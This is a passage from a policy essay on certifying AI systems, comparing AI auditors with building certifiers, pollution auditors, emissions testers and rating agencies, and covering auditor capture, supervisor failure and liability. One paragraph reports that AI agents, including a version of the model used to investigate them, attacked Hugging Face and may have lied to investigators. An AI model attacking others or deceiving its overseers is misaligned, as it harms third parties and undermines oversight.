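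The comparison with building inspection is weaker on later changes and on the code that inspectors check against. Most houses change little after they are built, major alterations usually need a new approval, and altering one house does not alter others. A developer can change a model for all its users at once without anyone's approval. Builders also knew in general terms how water gets into a wall, even when they neglected the problem, and the Hunn group could explain the leaks within months of its appointment. AI certifiers are still working out which failures to look for.

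These differences justify narrower certificates with shorter lives, not abandoning certification. A useful certificate would name the model version, the tests and their dates, the auditor's access, the level of assurance, and the changes that would invalidate the certificate. Buyers would find it less reassuring than a plain statement that the system is safe, and developers would find it harder to advertise, but an auditor could sign it honestly with the methods available in 2026.

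## Deciding who chooses and pays the certifier

An AI auditor may sign a more generous certificate than the one it could honestly sign if the developer decides who gets next year's audit. Illinois requires developers to hire their own auditors, and California's law also leaves the choice to them. Building certifiers worked under the same arrangement. Reviewers in Australia and England concluded that it made certifiers lenient, but they relied mostly on what people in the trade told them. In other industries, researchers have measured how far inspectors favour whoever picks and pays them, and have tested in an experiment in India whether a different arrangement would make inspectors more honest.

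### How leniency spreads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certifier finds a fault that should fail a client's product. It expects ten more jobs from this client, each worth $10,000 in profit. If it reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that the client will take all ten jobs to a rival, an average loss of $50,000. If it passes the product, there is a 2% chance that the fault will harm someone who then wins $1 million from the certifier, an average loss of $20,000. Passing the product therefore leaves the certifier $30,000 better off on average. Reporting the fault is more profitable only if the chance of a successful claim exceeds 5%.

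A small firm has even less reason to be strict. If it has $200,000 in assets and no insurance, it can lose at most $200,000, so the average cost of leniency falls to $4,000.

Other developers hear which certifier was lenient and take their work there. A lenient certifier can also skip some tests and charge less, which attracts even developers with nothing to hide. Strict firms lose clients until they relax their standards or close. This can happen without bribery, because a certifier who sincerely gives clients the benefit of the doubt will grow faster than one who doesn't, and after some years will issue most of the certificates.

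If the client no longer chose the certifier, being strict would not cost the certifier $50,000, and even a small risk of a claim would be reason enough to report honestly. Back-checks could also work while the client still chooses. Suppose a second inspector re-examines one job in five, and a certifier caught passing a faulty product loses $200,000 of business. That adds $40,000 to the average cost of leniency, bringing it to $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 cost of being strict.

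The example assumes that nobody who relies on certificates can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. If buyers could, a certificate from a strict certifier would be worth more to a developer with a good product, and certifiers might compete by being strict.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. An auditor visits three times a year and reports to both the factory and the state regulator. Under the original rules, the factory chose and paid the auditor, but no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while proper measurements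 at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested an alternative on 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half the factories at random for a new system that ran for two years, and left the rest under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the new system, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the pool paid the more accurate half of the auditors $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

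Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were above the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors had reported 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 19% there. Auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in their reports falsely showed a factory within the limit.

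The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported violations more often when the pool paid them than when the factory did. This suggests that striking off dishonest firms would not have been enough, because a firm's honesty depended on the system it was working under. Some false reporting remained under the new system, with auditors putting 39% of factories in the band just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

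Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the experimenters' own research centre. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose, probably because the regulator mostly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed what factories did when the factories expected the regulator to act on them. An AI scheme that makes auditors more honest but attaches no consequence to a bad report may change developers' behaviour very little.

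Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they called these figures "far from definitive". They had too few factories to test each part of the system separately, so they could not tell which parts produced the results. They argued that the parts depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or pass some of it back to the factory, and still file a false report. Without assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. A government that copies only one part shouldn't expect the same result. There is weaker evidence that two of the parts help on their own. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently faced a back-check became more accurate even at factories under the old system.

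Applying the findings to AI takes some care. A second team can measure a factory's pollution again within days and compare it with a legal limit. An AI back-checker could similarly repeat a test on a preserved copy of the model, but could not remeasure an auditor's judgement that a company's safety controls were adequate. The regulator had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, whereas few firms can yet audit a frontier AI developer. Two years may also have been too short for factories, auditors and back-checkers to learn to collude.

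In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. Software picks the auditor, without any official discretion, and the factory pays a fixed cost. J-PAL gives results for the experiment but not for the statewide scheme, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. 3ie, which funds evaluations and supported this one, attributes the reform partly to local conditions. A court had imposed the audits, citizens were campaigning against pollution, and even the factories agreed that the old system was failing. AI developers have not reached similar agreement about certification, which has barely started in their industry.

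### Emissions testers in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price, but the driver chooses the garage. At the time of the main study, the price was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. That study, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, all using a method that reads faults from the car's own computer.

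About 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7 cars in 100 failed, that is one more pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect was small, but it kept growing up to the sixth competitor, and it was slightly larger once the researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood.

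Garages near competitors might have passed more cars for some other reason, so Bennett and colleagues checked whether leniency rose only where a garage could lose customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's fleet, did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It mattered most for older models, whose results mechanics could manipulate more easily. When facing competition, new garages, which had few existing customers, were more lenient than established ones. The researchers did not assign competitors at random, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all these patterns.

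Because the state had fixed the price of the test, garages could not win customers by charging less, and many drivers mainly wanted a pass. Fixing the fee while letting the client choose the certifier therefore leaves the main incentive for leniency in place. Garages also earned very little from the test itself, while a regular customer's repairs could be worth far more. Servicing and repairing one 2006 model cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. An AI auditor that also sells advice to the companies it audits would have a similar reason to go easy on them, even if a law carefully controlled the audit fee.

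### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The company issuing the bonds usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. The results of studies on these agencies conflict more than those on garages, perhaps because investors lose money when a rating is wrong, so they have reason to care which agency issued it.

Credit rating agencies provide evidence on whether it matters who pays the certifier. Until 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors, while Moody's charged issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying, and matched Moody's after it began charging issuers. It raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit,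 where its conflict of interest was greater. But *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies that charged investors. This suggests the higher ratings may have been better informed. Perhaps a company tells more to an agency it has hired, which would also be an argument for letting an AI developer pick an auditor it trusts.

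Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how competition from Fitch affected ratings by Moody's and S&P. Fitch issued under a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. The paper compared industries where Fitch had a large share with those where it had a small one. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. One explanation they suggest is that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces.

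The result depends on whether the industries where Fitch grew already differed in some way that affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested several such possibilities and rejected them. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different method to control for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, which covers complex securities built from loans, found that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones. It also reports "suggestive evidence" that the established agencies became more generous in response.

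The clearest case of competition on quality comes from ratings of insurance companies. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, studied what happened when S&P entered a market that another agency had dominated. A single agency tends to put strong and weak insurers in the same grade, so the strong ones gain nothing from being better. A new agency with stricter standards can attract them because its rating sets them apart. Duflo and colleagues also report some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

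Strict certifiers won business in these cases because someone who relied on their ratings could recognise strictness and was willing to reward it. Drivers in New York gained nothing from a strict garage, and house buyers in New Zealand hardly knew one certifier from another. AI is probably somewhere in between. A bank that buys an AI system could learn which auditors are strict, but a member of the public harmed by the system will usually have had no say in choosing it or its auditor. An AI scheme could encourage competition on quality by publishing each auditor's methods and pass rates, and how often later incidents contradicted its reports. Until buyers consider such records, it would be unwise to rely on competition to keep auditors strict.

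### What each arrangement costs

Letting the developer choose its auditor is the cheapest arrangement for a government to run. The developer can hire an auditor who already understands its systems and whom it trusts with its secrets. The drawback is leniency, so a government that uses this arrangement will need frequent back-checks with serious consequences.

Random assignment removes the developer's power to reward a friendly auditor, but a randomly chosen auditor may lack the right skills and has to learn how the company works from scratch. Gujarat's experiment matched each firm's workload to its number of certified teams, and England's panel wants officials to consider an inspector's competence as well as its capacity. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. For a frontier AI developer, an assignment of two or three years seems more sensible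 than a new auditor every year. Random assignment also needs enough independent auditors to choose from. If only two firms were qualified and one had previously advised the developer, only the other could be assigned.

A pooled fund collects money from all developers and pays auditors the same whatever they find, but somebody has to set the fee. Auditors will skimp on the work if it is too low, as they did in Gujarat when paid the market price, and developers will overpay if it is too high. AI audits vary much more than factory measurements, so the body running the fund would have to agree a budget for each one and would need staff who understood the work. A few large developers would probably supply most of the money and could put pressure on that body. A pool also does little good if developers can still choose who receives the money, as drivers could in New York.

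An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a good reason to want an accurate audit, as the National House Building Council did when it sold warranties on the houses it inspected. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses its policy covers, and competition for a large AI developer's premiums could make it lenient too. Changing who pays can just change the direction of the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that when investors pay for ratings, their preferences can bias the ratings, although scrutiny from a company's more sophisticated investors reduces the effect. Insurers must also be willing to cover AI at all, and New Zealand's insurers stopped covering building certifiers when the risk became hard to estimate.

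State inspectors don't need to win clients, but the state has to hire experts whom AI companies also want, and pay them out of taxes or fees. A state can also give its inspectors too few resources, as Grenfell's council did. In Gujarat, the same researchers tested more frequent state inspections alongside the new audits. Their grant report, posted on Grantome, describes a modest improvement in compliance at a high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many more factories to get a few to clean up.

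Compulsory rotation limits how long an auditor can work for one client. In the worked example, cutting the future jobs at stake from ten to three would reduce the cost of strictness from $50,000 to $15,000, which is below the $20,000 average cost of leniency. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors still falsified readings, probably because a reputation for leniency also wins work from other clients. A calculation based on one client's jobs leaves that out. A new auditor can have no reason to hide a predecessor's mistakes, but has to learn about the company from scratch. Congress did not adopt rotation for company auditors when it reformed accounting in 2002, although three former heads of the US financial regulator supported it.

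Of the options here, only the combination of random assignment, a fee set in advance and back-checks has strong experimental support. It would suit compulsory AI audits such as those in Illinois, provided that assignments last several years and officials first exclude auditors who have conflicts of interest or lack the right skills. It is much harder to use where audits are voluntary, because a developer assigned a strict auditor could skip the audit.

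### Payment rules in the AI laws

Under the text of California's SB 813 on GovBuddy, an IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but no payment may depend on the result. New Zealand's 1991 Act has a similar ban. Both stop a company from paying, say, $50,000 for a pass and nothing for a fail, but neither stops it from hiring a different certifier the next year.

The reference to market rates is also a weak safeguard, because in Gujarat the market rate often did not cover the cost of doing the job properly. The word "reasonable" might let the agency object to a price that low, but the law sets no minimum. The agency could ask IVOs to disclose their fees and the hours they worked, and treat an unusually cheap audit as a warning sign.

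SB 813 sets minimum criteria for the agency to consider when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, so the agency could add tougher ones. It could limit the share of an IVO's income that comes from any one developer. It could also require IVOs to report every client that left within a year of an unfavourable audit. If clients routinely leave strict auditors and stay with lenient ones, these reports would show the pattern early. Developers would still choose their IVOs under both measures, but the income limit would weaken a developer's threat to leave, and the reports would make it harder to hide a departure after an unfavourable audit.

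California's other law, AB 1405, bars registered auditors from having personal or business ties that would impair their independence, and from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also protects auditors' staff who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The digests on CalMatters show that earlier versions also barred an auditor from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The digest of the final law contains neither period, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. The rule on ties that impair independence might apply if the two had an understanding beforehand, but that would be hard to prove.

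Illinois's ban on financial ties alone would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a friendlier one. The EU's AI Act generally lets the developer of a stand-alone system choose any notified body, so notified bodies will also have to compete for clients. These laws deal mostly with ties that exist during an audit, but in the worked example the pressure came from the jobs that might follow it.

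### Dependence on access

Changing who pays an AI auditor does not make it fully independent, because the developer also controls what the auditor needs to see. A building certifier can walk around the site, although it may arrive too late to see behind the cladding. An AI auditor needs the developer to provide the model, internal records and often the computing power. The certifiers of Grenfell's panels and insulation similarly relied on their clients for information. An AI developer that dislikes one report can provide less for the next. This is a separate form of certifier capture, which can happen even if the developer pays the auditor nothing.

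METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Over six days, the investigators used an OpenAI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

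Nothing in this account shows that METR softened its findings. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. But an evaluator that expects to need another $400,000 of credits could lose them by annoying the company that supplies them, just as the certifier in the worked example could lose ten future jobs. A smaller auditor might not have been able to do the work without the free credits.

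METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows a different kind of dependence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR's need for access did not stop it from saying that Anthropic's risk report had understated the acceleration. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot tell whether the redacted passages would have supported a harsher or milder conclusion.

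Auditors' dependence on free computing power is probably the easier one to end. A pooled fund could buy credits for them at the normal price, although one large inquiry could use up much of a small fund. Auditors could also run their analysis on another company's models if the developer let its records leave its systems. Developers have good reasons to be careful about that, since the records may contain customers' data or details that would help an attacker.

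Auditors' access to records needs legal backing. The Illinois Act gives auditors access to whatever is reasonably necessary, which is stronger than access the developer can withdraw. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for general-purpose models, and TNW reports that a third of its members can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer. An auditor could also list in its report everything it requested but did not receive, so readers could see where the developer had limited the inquiry.

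Redactions are harder to handle because Anthropic's reason for them may be sound. Publishing a method that speeds up AI research could do more harm than leaving readers unable to check METR's conclusion. A law could instead require the developer to show the full report to a government official, who would confirm that the public version is fair. That official would have to understand the evidence and keep it secret, so the government would again need to hire people with skills that AI companies are competing for.

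## Supervising certifiers and handling their failure

The body that supervises certifiers would also have to check redacted audit reports. It already has to decide who may certify, limit each firm to work it can do competently, recheck a sample of its results, and suspend or remove a firm that falls short. It also has to publish these decisions promptly, because people keep relying on a certifier until they hear of a problem. When a firm closes, somebody has to finish its inspections, decide whether its certificates are still valid, and keep its files. Under New Zealand's 1991 Act, the Building Industry Authority supervised certifiers.

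### Six buildings in North Shore

The Authority employed 13 people. Its only income was a levy on building work, which the government cut in 1994 from $1 to 80 cents per $1,000. It approved private certifiers and reviewed the inspection work of more than 70 local authorities. In 1995 it reviewed seven, and at that rate reviewing them all would have taken about a decade.

North Shore City Council was one of the seven. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *North Shore City Council v The Attorney-General* (2012), the Authority's consultants interviewed staff there, collected documents and visited six buildings. All six were finished or nearly finished, so cladding would have hidden any missing flashings. The sample was also small. If one building in five had a serious fault that a visitor could see, six random visits would still have a 26% chance of finding none.

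The consultants reported that, apart from some anomalies, the buildings satisfactorily met the code. They also warned that the council seemed short of field inspectors, that half-hour slots for site visits were causing problems, and that one breach of the code was serious. A second review, in 2001, was generally approving, but a third, in 2003, was scathing. It found that the council had too few staff, trained them badly, used inadequate checklists, examined the wrong things and inspected too seldom. By 2003 the leaks were public and reviewers knew what to look for, which is a likelier explanation for the harsher findings than a decline in the council's work.

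### The council sues its supervisor

The council had approved plans for The Grange, an apartment block, in April 1999 and certified the building a year later. It leaked, and the owners sued the council. While their claim was under way, the council sought a contribution from the Crown, which had inherited the Authority's liabilities. The council later settled with the owners for a substantial sum but kept up its claim against the Crown. It argued that the 1995 report had given it a "clean bill of health" and so stopped it from improving its inspections. It also argued that the Authority should have corrected the report after April 1998, when the surveyors Prendos began writing to the Authority about leaking walls, and that the Authority owed a duty of care directly to the apartment owners.

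In June 2012 the court threw out every claim before trial, by four judges to one. The majority accepted that a careless review could foreseeably cause such losses, but thought the Authority was too far removed from those losses to owe a duty. Parliament had given it the power to review councils so that it could inform the minister. It could report a failing council to the minister, who could appoint someone to take over in a serious case, but it could not itself order a council to change its methods.

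The majority also thought the council could look after itself. It was much larger than the Authority, set its own fees and had a legal duty to gather the information it needed. The council was in effect asking the Authority to protect it from its own negligence, and the judges knew of no case in which a public body had won such a claim against another. Justice Tipping reached the same result on the narrower ground that the council could not reasonably have relied on the report. The Act made the council responsible for enforcing the code in its own district, and nothing in the report relieved it of that duty.

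Chief Justice Elias would have let all the claims go to trial. She saw the Act as a system of "interlocking assurance" in which each body's checks supported the others'. The Authority could give binding rulings on whether a building met the code, and a council that followed one in good faith could not be sued for doing so. But a council that did not know its methods were in doubt had no reason to ask for a ruling. If the Authority knew of the danger in 1998 and stayed silent, she wrote, it had deprived the council of that protection.

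The majority had the stronger argument about the 1995 report, because a council told that it was short of inspectors could hardly claim to have been reassured. Its answer on the 1998 letters is less satisfying. The council had framed that claim as a failure to correct the report, and the majority held that it was too late to plead a separate duty to warn. The court therefore never decided whether a supervisor that learns of a widespread danger must tell the councils it supervises.

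### No duty over private certifiers either

The majority said that the Authority had less power over councils than over private certifiers, which it could investigate, suspend or strike off. By that reasoning, a claim over its supervision of a certifier should have been stronger, but the Court of Appeal had already rejected one in December 2005. Mondaq's *NZ Local Government Bulletin* (2005) summarises the case, which concerned Sacramento, a leaking complex of 153 units with a repair bill of about $20 million. Approved Building Certifiers had inspected the complex, and the claimants said that the Authority had supervised the firm carelessly and approved an insurance policy that paid no more than $2 million.

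The court held that the Authority owed the owners no duty on either point. It compared approving certifiers to a judge's work, which courts are reluctant to expose to negligence claims. It also reasoned that demanding too much insurance could have kept certifiers out of a market that Parliament wanted to open. Building Today reported that, in a later case about another firm, Compass, the High Court rejected claims that the Authority should have investigated Compass or told the council when it changed the limits on Compass's work.

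The courts had protected the Authority in most of its work supervising certifiers, but it could still be sued over careless rulings on disputed buildings and careless accreditation of products.

### What a supervisor that cannot be sued can lose

There are good reasons to limit who can sue a supervisor. In the Grange case, the Court of Appeal feared that liability would make the Authority too cautious in advising the minister, or unwilling to review councils at all. The Authority could be sued over its accreditation of building products, and its slowness to accredit them is consistent with that fear, although manufacturers also had an easier route through industry appraisals. But liability might not have worried individual officials much, because the Act protected them personally if they acted in good faith, and taxpayers would ultimately have paid.

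The Authority did lose political support. The New Zealand Government's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* records that the minister had demanded to know why the Authority had not told him about leaky buildings until 30 April 2002, four years after Prendos first wrote to it. Its chairman apologised but maintained that any earlier information would have been anecdotal. The government moved oversight of the Authority to another ministry, and Parliament abolished the Authority in the 2004 Act.

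These penalties came after the leaks had become a scandal. A supervisor that mainly fears scandal has a reason to keep quiet about a weak certifier for as long as it can. The law therefore has to put other pressure on supervisors, such as a deadline for publishing each review or an outside body that rechecks some of their decisions. California faces the same problem, because state law generally makes public bodies immune from claims over discretionary decisions to grant, refuse or revoke a licence or similar approval.

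### CodeMark loses its certifiers

New Zealand's ministry, MBIE, later showed a similar reluctance over CodeMark, a voluntary scheme it runs in which private certifiers approve building products. Councils must accept a CodeMark certificate as proof that a product meets the code when builders use the product as the certificate specifies. A separate accreditation body, JAS-ANZ, checks the certifiers.

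The busiest certifier was CertMark, a firm from Queensland. RNZ's *Building products certifier CertMark allowed to carry on despite failing reviews* (2019) used internal documents to trace officials' doubts about it back to 2014. A review found 23 faults in CertMark's certificates and between one and four in those of each of three other certifiers. Officials sounded a warning in May 2014 but did not suspend any certificate until July 2018, and CertMark issued about 40 more in the meantime.

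The ministry told RNZ that it had not disclosed its concerns because it had not suspended or revoked any certificates. On that reasoning, it could keep them private for as long as it put off acting. When it later suspended CertMark's certificates for aluminium panels, the panels on a convention centre under construction in Auckland had to be replaced at a cost of $25 million.

By July 2019 three of CodeMark's seven certifiers had gone, and they had issued almost 70% of the scheme's 183 certificates, according to Pennington's *Uncertainty for CodeMark future after certifier departures*. State-owned AsureQuality had voluntarily stopped issuing certificates. JAS-ANZ had revoked the accreditation of Beal, a Wellington firm, and suspended CertMark on 10 July. CertMark left the scheme twelve days later, leaving 63 certificates behind.

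MBIE's *CertMark International withdraws from NZ CodeMark scheme* (2019) announced that those certificates were valid for as long as they stayed on its public register. Auckland Council said it had no power to refuse them. MBIE had treated Beal's certificates the same way, although Beal could no longer audit, correct or suspend them. MBIE took over advising on their validity and began to review them all. The register was not reliable enough to support this policy. RNZ reported that eight certificates had gone missing from it in mid-2018, and that months later JAS-ANZ still had not told MBIE what their status was.

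Keeping the certificates valid spared manufacturers who had done nothing wrong, but left the owners of new buildings exposed to any unsound certificates. It was also only a temporary measure, because each product needed an annual audit. The ministry warned CertMark's clients that their certificates would lapse unless they hired a new certifier, who would in effect have to assess the product from scratch. The four remaining firms did not have to accept these clients, and one person in the industry told Pennington that the firms could not possibly handle the work.

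AsureQuality's departure went better. Jason Bardell, a supplier who held one of its certificates, said AsureQuality had done everything it could to help and that moving to a new certifier cost no more than a normal annual audit. A certifier that leaves by choice can hand over its files and explain its decisions, while one that leaves under suspicion may do neither. Its successor also has good reason to distrust its work.

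The government tightened the rules in 2022. Under MBIE's *CodeMark Scheme Rules 2023-1* (2023), certifiers and certificates must be registered with the ministry. A new certifier that reviews a certificate becomes responsible for it in place of the firm that issued it.

### Suspension without closure

A certifier may keep working after its accreditation is suspended. In February 2026 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) suspended all the accreditation of the British Board of Agrément, which had approved the panels used on Grenfell Tower. *BBA standards body has own accreditation suspended* (Prior, 2026) reported that the Board attributed the suspension to paperwork after a change in its corporate structure and said it had nothing to do with its competence. The Board could not issue accredited certificates, but said its work was continuing as usual.

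UKAS expects most suspensions to last up to three months, with a maximum of nine. The Board's suspension was still in force on 6 August, according to NFRC's *BBA Release FAQ Guidance as UKAS Suspension Continues* (2026). UKAS publishes a list of suspended bodies, which CodeMark's customers would have found useful in 2014. But the Board's entries give only its name and location, the standard concerned and the date, so a builder could not tell whether the cause was a late form or a dangerous certificate. A public notice should state the reason for a suspension and which existing certificates it puts in doubt.

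### Certificates after an EU notified body closes

The EU's AI Act covers the closure of a certifier in far more detail than the American laws do. A notified body that plans to stop work must tell its clients at least a year ahead. Its certificates can stay valid for nine months after it stops, but only if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. The new body must fully reassess each system before issuing a new certificate.

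If a member state withdraws a notified body's designation, the body's certificates can also last nine months, with possible extensions. A successor must again take responsibility, and the authorities in the developer's country must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the designation is only suspended, certificates generally stay valid if the suspending authority confirms within a month that there is no such risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem. They can also stay valid if that authority bars changes to them and a competent body keeps monitoring the systems. These rules don't cover certificates that the notified body should never have issued, which the state must make it suspend or withdraw. The state must also make sure that somebody keeps the notified body's files and that other authorities can see them.

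These rules settle matters that had to be improvised under CodeMark, but they work only if a successor has the capacity to take over. If they had applied to CertMark, each of its 63 certificates would have needed one of four firms to accept it, and all four were free to refuse. An AI developer that could not find a new certifier would have to stop selling a system that legally requires a certificate, even if nothing was wrong with the system. Authorities may therefore hesitate to remove a bad notified body while few others exist. A state could reduce this reluctance by paying a second body to keep spare capacity, or by allowing a public laboratory to take over the work.

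### What California has left open

California's SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. In the text on GovBuddy, those procedures must consider six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
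- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity

The list covers misconduct and incompetence well but doesn't mention insolvency or loss of insurance, which closed most of New Zealand's private certifiers. The agency could add them. The law does not expressly let the agency limit an IVO to certain kinds of system instead of suspending it. It also doesn't expressly let the agency inspect an IVO's files or repeat its tests as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. An IVO doesn't have to send in its audit reports, so the agency could have trouble finding the misrepresentations that the law requires it to consider.

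SB 813 has no rules on what happens after an IVO closes or loses its designation. Nobody has to take over its unfinished audits, and no public body acts as a backup, as councils do for private building inspectors in England. When Corporate Approved Inspectors failed there, its certificates for completed parts of buildings stayed valid, according to the *Corporate Approved Inspectors Limited operational notice for project owners*. California's law does not state the status of an IVO's past reports, even though a court may later consider the audits behind them. A report from an IVO that closed for lack of money may be sound, while one from an IVO that lied in its application needs rechecking, so readers should be able to find out why an IVO closed or lost its designation.

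An IVO that redacts its annual report to the state must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law sets no retention period for the test results and notes behind its audits, and does not specify who would hold them if the firm dissolved. After A1 closed, Auckland's councils were reluctant to sign off work that they had not seen inspected. An AI auditor's successor would have the same difficulty without the auditor's files.

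The agency could fill many of these gaps by requiring every applicant to submit a closure plan that names a successor, promises several months' notice and places the audit files with an independent custodian. Developers would have to consent to the transfer in advance, because the files may contain their secrets. The agency could also keep a public register that marks each past audit as standing, under review or withdrawn. Compensation for people who were harmed would need separate arrangements.

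Illinois has a harder problem with records, because its Act names no supervisor and lets developers restrict what auditors copy or write down. If an auditor there closed, much of the evidence for its conclusions might exist only on the developer's premises. The legislature could require the developer to preserve that evidence and a copy of the model as tested, so that another auditor could repeat the work.

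## Deciding how a certificate affects the AI developer's liability

An AI developer may well outlast its certifier, so an injured person will usually sue the developer first. Lawmakers can let a certificate block that lawsuit, give the certificate no effect, or choose something in between. The adjudicators held the Putmans' builder liable even though a certifier had passed the house. In 2025 California's legislature considered giving AI developers far more protection than that builder had, but by 2026 it had dropped nearly all of that protection.

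### Five possible effects

Suppose an AI product with a certificate from a private auditor tells a patient, Ana, that she can safely take two medicines together. She ends up in hospital, which costs her $200,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The developer had ignored several reports of the same mistake, and the auditor had never tested the product's advice on combining medicines. Ana sues the developer for negligence.

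Under *full immunity*, the court dismisses her claim because the product had a certificate. She never gets to show anyone the earlier reports.

An *affirmative defence* defeats a claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true. The developer must raise the defence and prove that it applies, and Ana can dispute this by arguing that the certificate had expired or covered an older version of the product. If the certificate was valid, she loses unless the law makes an exception that fits her case. An exception for intentional harm would not help her, because the developer ignored the reports but did not mean to hurt anyone.

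With a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, the court assumes that the developer was careful until Ana produces evidence that it was not. The ignored reports are such evidence, if she can get them from the developer. A claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that any credible evidence can overcome changes little. If overcoming it takes overwhelming evidence, the presumption could defeat many sound claims.

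If the certificate is *mere evidence*, the jury weighs it along with all the other evidence. The developer can cite the certificate in its defense, and Ana's lawyer can point out what the auditor did not test.

If the certificate has *no effect*, the court decides the case as it would have without one. Something close to this can happen under *strict liability*, which makes the maker of a defective product pay for injuries even if it was careful. A certificate of good safety management is then irrelevant, though good test results might still help show that the product was not defective. American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product for this purpose.

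### The case for protecting certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that government authorise private bodies to check whether AI developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers that volunteered for these checks would in return gain protection from some lawsuits. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813 in California, and at two free-market research organisations.

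Ball's argument starts from the speed of AI progress. A capability that is expensive today may cost a tenth as much within about a year, so many more people, including criminals, could afford it. Ball doubts that a central regulator or the usual standards bodies could adapt fast enough. Under Ball's proposal, government could authorise as many private bodies as it liked, and they could try different standards and ways of checking. Joining would be voluntary, so the scheme would have to offer developers something better than their existing legal position.

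The protection would cover only *user misuse*, meaning harm that a customer causes with the model. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud someone, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ana could still sue the developer, because she used the product as its maker intended. Ball left out self-driving cars, robots and drones, which existing law seemed to handle reasonably well. He also did not propose protection from civil rights or consumer protection claims. The private bodies would oversee whole companies, since developers change their models almost weekly.

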